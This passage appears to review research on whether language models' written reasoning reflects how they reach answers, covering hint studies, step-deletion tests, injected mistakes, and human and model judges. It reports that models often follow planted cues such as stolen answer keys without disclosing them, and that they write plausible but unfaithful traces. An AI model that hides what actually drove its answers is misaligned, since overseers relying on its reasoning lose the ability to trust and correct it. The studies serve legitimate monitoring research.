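Researchers have mainly used two kinds of test. A hint study plants a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions using it. A step study deletes, alters or cuts off part of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes early examples of both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that such cues swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues truncated, corrupted and reworded the reasoning of Claude models, and found that its influence on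 the answer varied a lot between tasks.

### Planting a hint

Young's own hint study covers 12 reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions, some of them graduate-level science. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. With the five hints that added text to the prompt, models switched 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

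The reasoning text disclosed the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young took the hint types from a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, that study found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, so the earlier rate did not replicate. The new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge may have accepted looser acknowledgments.

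The choice of judge matters a lot. Young also tried a pipeline that searches for telltale phrases and sends only the unclear cases to three other language models:

| Hint | Answers switched | Disclosed, Claude judge | Disclosed, phrase search first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
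| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint probably has the largest gap because a phrase search accepts any mention of what the professor believes, even if the trace then justifies the same answer as if the opinion had made no difference.

Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint, since almost any change to a prompt alters a few answers. Young's sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches. If chance produces close to that many, it could account for over a quarter of the 650 switches in the first row. In those cases, the hint would have had no influence for the reasoning to disclose.

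Readers who see only the final answer may still miss the disclosure. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one option, so an answer without an explanation would also be natural.

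A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a hint may still have produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint studies wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. For some models, other tests rated as faithful more than half of the traces that had failed the hint test. Letting models write more raised the rate at which they disclosed the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning.

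Suppose a prompt adds that a professor thinks Erin is cold. The model writes, "Erin is rough. Rough people are cold. So Erin is cold", and answers "true". The model has invented a fact and left out the professor's influence. But if changing "rough" to "quiet" would have changed the answer, the model still reached its answer through the text. The hint steered the reasoning toward an answer, much as a dominant selector does.

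Even a model that discloses that it followed the professor's hint can write further steps that have no effect on its answer. Hint studies measure whether the reasoning leaves out a particular influence, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the trace.

### Deleting one step at a time

Step studies test the text more directly. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks, mostly with several hundred examples per task. They removed one sentence of a model's reasoning, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for an answer. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". They also gave the model the question with only one sentence of its reasoning, and call the share of sentences that recovered the answer "sufficiency". (Jia and colleagues use both words for properties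 of a whole trace.)

| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | School math: necessity | School math: sufficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 74% to 88% on five of the six tasks and 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini's answers depend on the reasoning it writes, while most other models write reasoning that their answers don't depend on.

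But the o4-mini figures look too extreme to be real. The film-review task has only two answers, positive and negative. If deleting a sentence had left the model guessing, it would still have kept its answer about half the time, and it could still see the review. It would have had to switch to the opposite sentiment 88.3% of the time after a deletion, and 98.4% of the time when given the review and a single sentence of its own reasoning.

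More likely, the scoring program couldn't read an answer in many of the responses and counted them as changes. A similar problem had already inflated the necessity for Claude on news topics earlier in the study, which fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected how the program extracted answers. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, scored 0% on film reviews when asked to answer without reasoning, which is again far worse than guessing. The raw responses are available only on request, so readers of the paper can't check this.

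Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and describe the pattern as confirmed across several laboratories. That confirmation comes from their own tests of models from several companies, not from another team repeating the experiment. Their classification of the models is also doubtful. They group GPT-OSS-120B, whose necessity on film reviews was 0.3%, with the general-purpose models, but Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning. They also class Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained this way because of how it behaved in their tests, which makes the argument circular.

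Although the low scores are easier to believe, they are harder to interpret. For example, one of GPT-5.4's explanations for calling a review negative gives three reasons: "slow" is a criticism, the tone is critical, and the viewer seems dissatisfied. Each reason supports the answer on its own, so deleting one doesn't change the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this kind of redundancy with a bound, but two independent routes to an answer are enough to make necessity zero. If either of two sentences supports the answer by itself, deleting one leaves the other, and the answer doesn't change. They argue that if a model has *k* independent routes, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time, so a necessity of 0.1% would require an implausible 1,000 routes.

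An unchanged answer can therefore mean that the model ignored its reasoning, the reasoning was redundant, or the remaining text still stated the answer. Deleting all of the reasoning would rule out the last two possibilities. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent by replacing Llama's reasoning with dots, so their test is much better evidence that a model didn't need the text.

### Harder tasks

Intuitively, a model should depend more on its written reasoning when it can't solve the problem without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by putting mistakes into the reasoning:

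1. The model answers a question correctly, with at least three written steps.
2. The experimenters alter one step. On math problems, they change a number or an operation. On other questions, they might insert a false claim or rule out the right answer.
3. They delete everything after the altered step.
4. The model continues from there, with the question still in view, and gives a new answer.

They classified a wrong new answer as error propagation. If the model recovered the right answer, they recorded whether it explicitly corrected the mistake or just carried on as if the mistake weren't there. The table shows the results for three models on school math (GSM8K), exams in many subjects (MMLU), and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

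| Model | Questions | Correct without interference | Mistake led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | School math | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| | Exams | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| | Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School math | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| | Exams | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| | Hard reasoning | 40.1% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | School math | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| | Exams | 52.4% | 2.7% |
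| | Hard reasoning | 20.2% | 16.8% |

The Gemma figures come from 21,238 continuations. The kind of mistake also differed between the school math and the other questions, so Jia and Mu made a fairer comparison using only numerical mistakes. These led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school math but 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. Across 29 exam subjects with the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

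The pattern held for Llama but not clearly for the DeepSeek model, which followed few mistakes even on exams where it often answered incorrectly. Jia and Mu suggest that it learned to check its work during training. But they also kept only its longer traces, which changed the mix of questions.

Human reviewers found that automatic scoring had inflated the rate for hard reasoning. In a random sample, they put it at 24% instead of 44%, compared with 15% for exams and 0% for school math. The order stayed the same, but the differences were smaller. Jia and Mu didn't test any model with 70 billion parameters or more, so it isn't clear whether the pattern holds for today's leading models.

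When a model follows an inserted mistake, the text has affected its answer. But some insertions only asserted a wrong answer confidently, so a model could follow them without reasoning from any step. The numerical mistakes are better evidence that the model reasons from the steps, since it has to carry the wrong number through a calculation.

Recovering from a mistake in the reasoning text doesn't show that the text had no effect on the answer, either. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has read its reasoning and corrected it. Jia and Mu try to separate such corrections from silent recoveries, but the share of recoveries classified as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the judge's instructions.

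Hard tasks can thus make a model depend on its reasoning text without any architectural limit. But how hard a task is depends on the model. Gemma followed 22.3% of the mistakes on exams and Llama followed 62.8%, and a better model might need no written reasoning for either set. A developer who switched to a more capable model could lose the dependence without seeing any change in the traces. If a system deletes the question before answering, even a more capable model has to rely on the trace.

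### Bias while writing and while reading

Removing the direct path still leaves the question of how the model chose what to write. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first measured how likely each model was to give each answer without any reasoning, and used this as a stand-in for its prior belief, *B*. They then split reasoning into two stages:

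P(*T*, *A* | *Q*, *B*) = P(*T* | *Q*, *B*) × P(*A* | *Q*, *T*, *B*)

The first factor covers writing the trace, and the second covers reading it to choose an answer. A belief can affect both.

Their most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on questions about everyday knowledge. When the model was confident from the start, its reasoning tended to be shorter, gave fewer reasons against the other options, and more often supported the answer it already favored. Writing out the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, which was 71.1% without it and 69.0% with it. On algebra problems, where the model had less basis for an answer at first, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3%.

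Wan and colleagues separated the stages by having four stronger language models decide which answer each trace supported, then checking whether Mistral chose it. As Mistral's initial belief became more confidently wrong, its overall accuracy fell steadily, while its ability to follow the trace changed much less. Most of the additional errors therefore came from writing a trace that supported the wrong answer.

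This matters for restricted designs because hiding the question from the last module changes only the second factor. The module can no longer use a belief about that particular question to override the trace, but a selector that favors an answer for the same reason Mistral did can still choose statements that support it. Wan and colleagues' results are correlations in small models, and a selector that can pass on only supplied sentences has less freedom than a model that writes unrestricted text. Even so, the bias they found is mainly in the first factor, which hiding the question doesn't change.

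### What readers and model judges can detect

Readers usually have only the reasoning text and can't rerun the model with altered steps. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well readers can tell which sentences influenced later ones. They took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school math problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. The deleted sentence counted as influential if the rewritten one meant something different.

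The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the earlier sentence whose deletion had changed the later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

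In a question about a runner's weekly distance, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", even though an earlier sentence gives the 60-meter figure. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model started its next sentence by planning what to find first.

The participants couldn't predict what the model would write next, but this doesn't show that they would fail to recognize a post-hoc explanation. The model might have stated the sprint distance one sentence later and reached the same total by the same calculation. The study didn't test whether any of the sentences affected the final answer.

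*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures a similar mismatch without human readers. For each step, it identifies a smallest set of earlier steps from which the step follows, then estimates how much the rest of the earlier text still helps predict the step, given the question and that set. In Erin's proof, "Erin is green" follows from "Erin is kind" and a rule in the question. If an earlier remark that Erin is young also makes the model more likely to write "green", the model is relying on something its argument doesn't use.

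They found that answers with more of this hidden dependence tended to be more uncertain, but not consistently less accurate. However, every comparison includes the question, so a model that ignored its reasoning and answered from the question alone would show no hidden dependence at that step by their measure.

Language models can also judge whether a reasoning trace is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, then tested 11 automatic methods against those labels. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful traces it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A language model that judged whole traces did best overall. It scored between 65 and 79 on traces from two small open models, and between 42 and 71 on traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

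Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. But part of the drop in F1 occurs simply because there are fewer unfaithful traces to find, which tends to lower the score. On one set of math problems, random guessing had an F1 of 40.7 on traces from the small Qwen model but only 10.1 on those from GPT-4o-mini.

A larger problem is that the experts couldn't observe how the models reached their answers either. They looked for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. A judge that agrees with them can recognize what experts find suspicious, which is closer to plausibility than to causal faithfulness. The experts labeled 38.25% of traces on hard logic problems unfaithful, compared with 18.18% on easy ones, whereas Jia and Mu found that text had more influence on hard tasks. This apparent conflict may arise because a trace can skip steps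 and still determine the answer.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, run a model with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A judge reads the prompt, reasoning and answer from the run with the cue, and predicts what the model would answer without it. They then check this prediction against the model's answer in the run without the cue.

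They then trained the model to write reasoning that made these predictions more accurate. For GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the judges' score by about 35 points on a scale of 100. Much of the difficulty had therefore come from what the reasoning left out. But in part of the training, the model rewrote its reasoning to say that the cue had influenced it. This makes the text a better report of the model's behavior without making the answer depend on the text. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer, and when the judges had to predict answers to related questions, their accuracy rose by only about 2 points.
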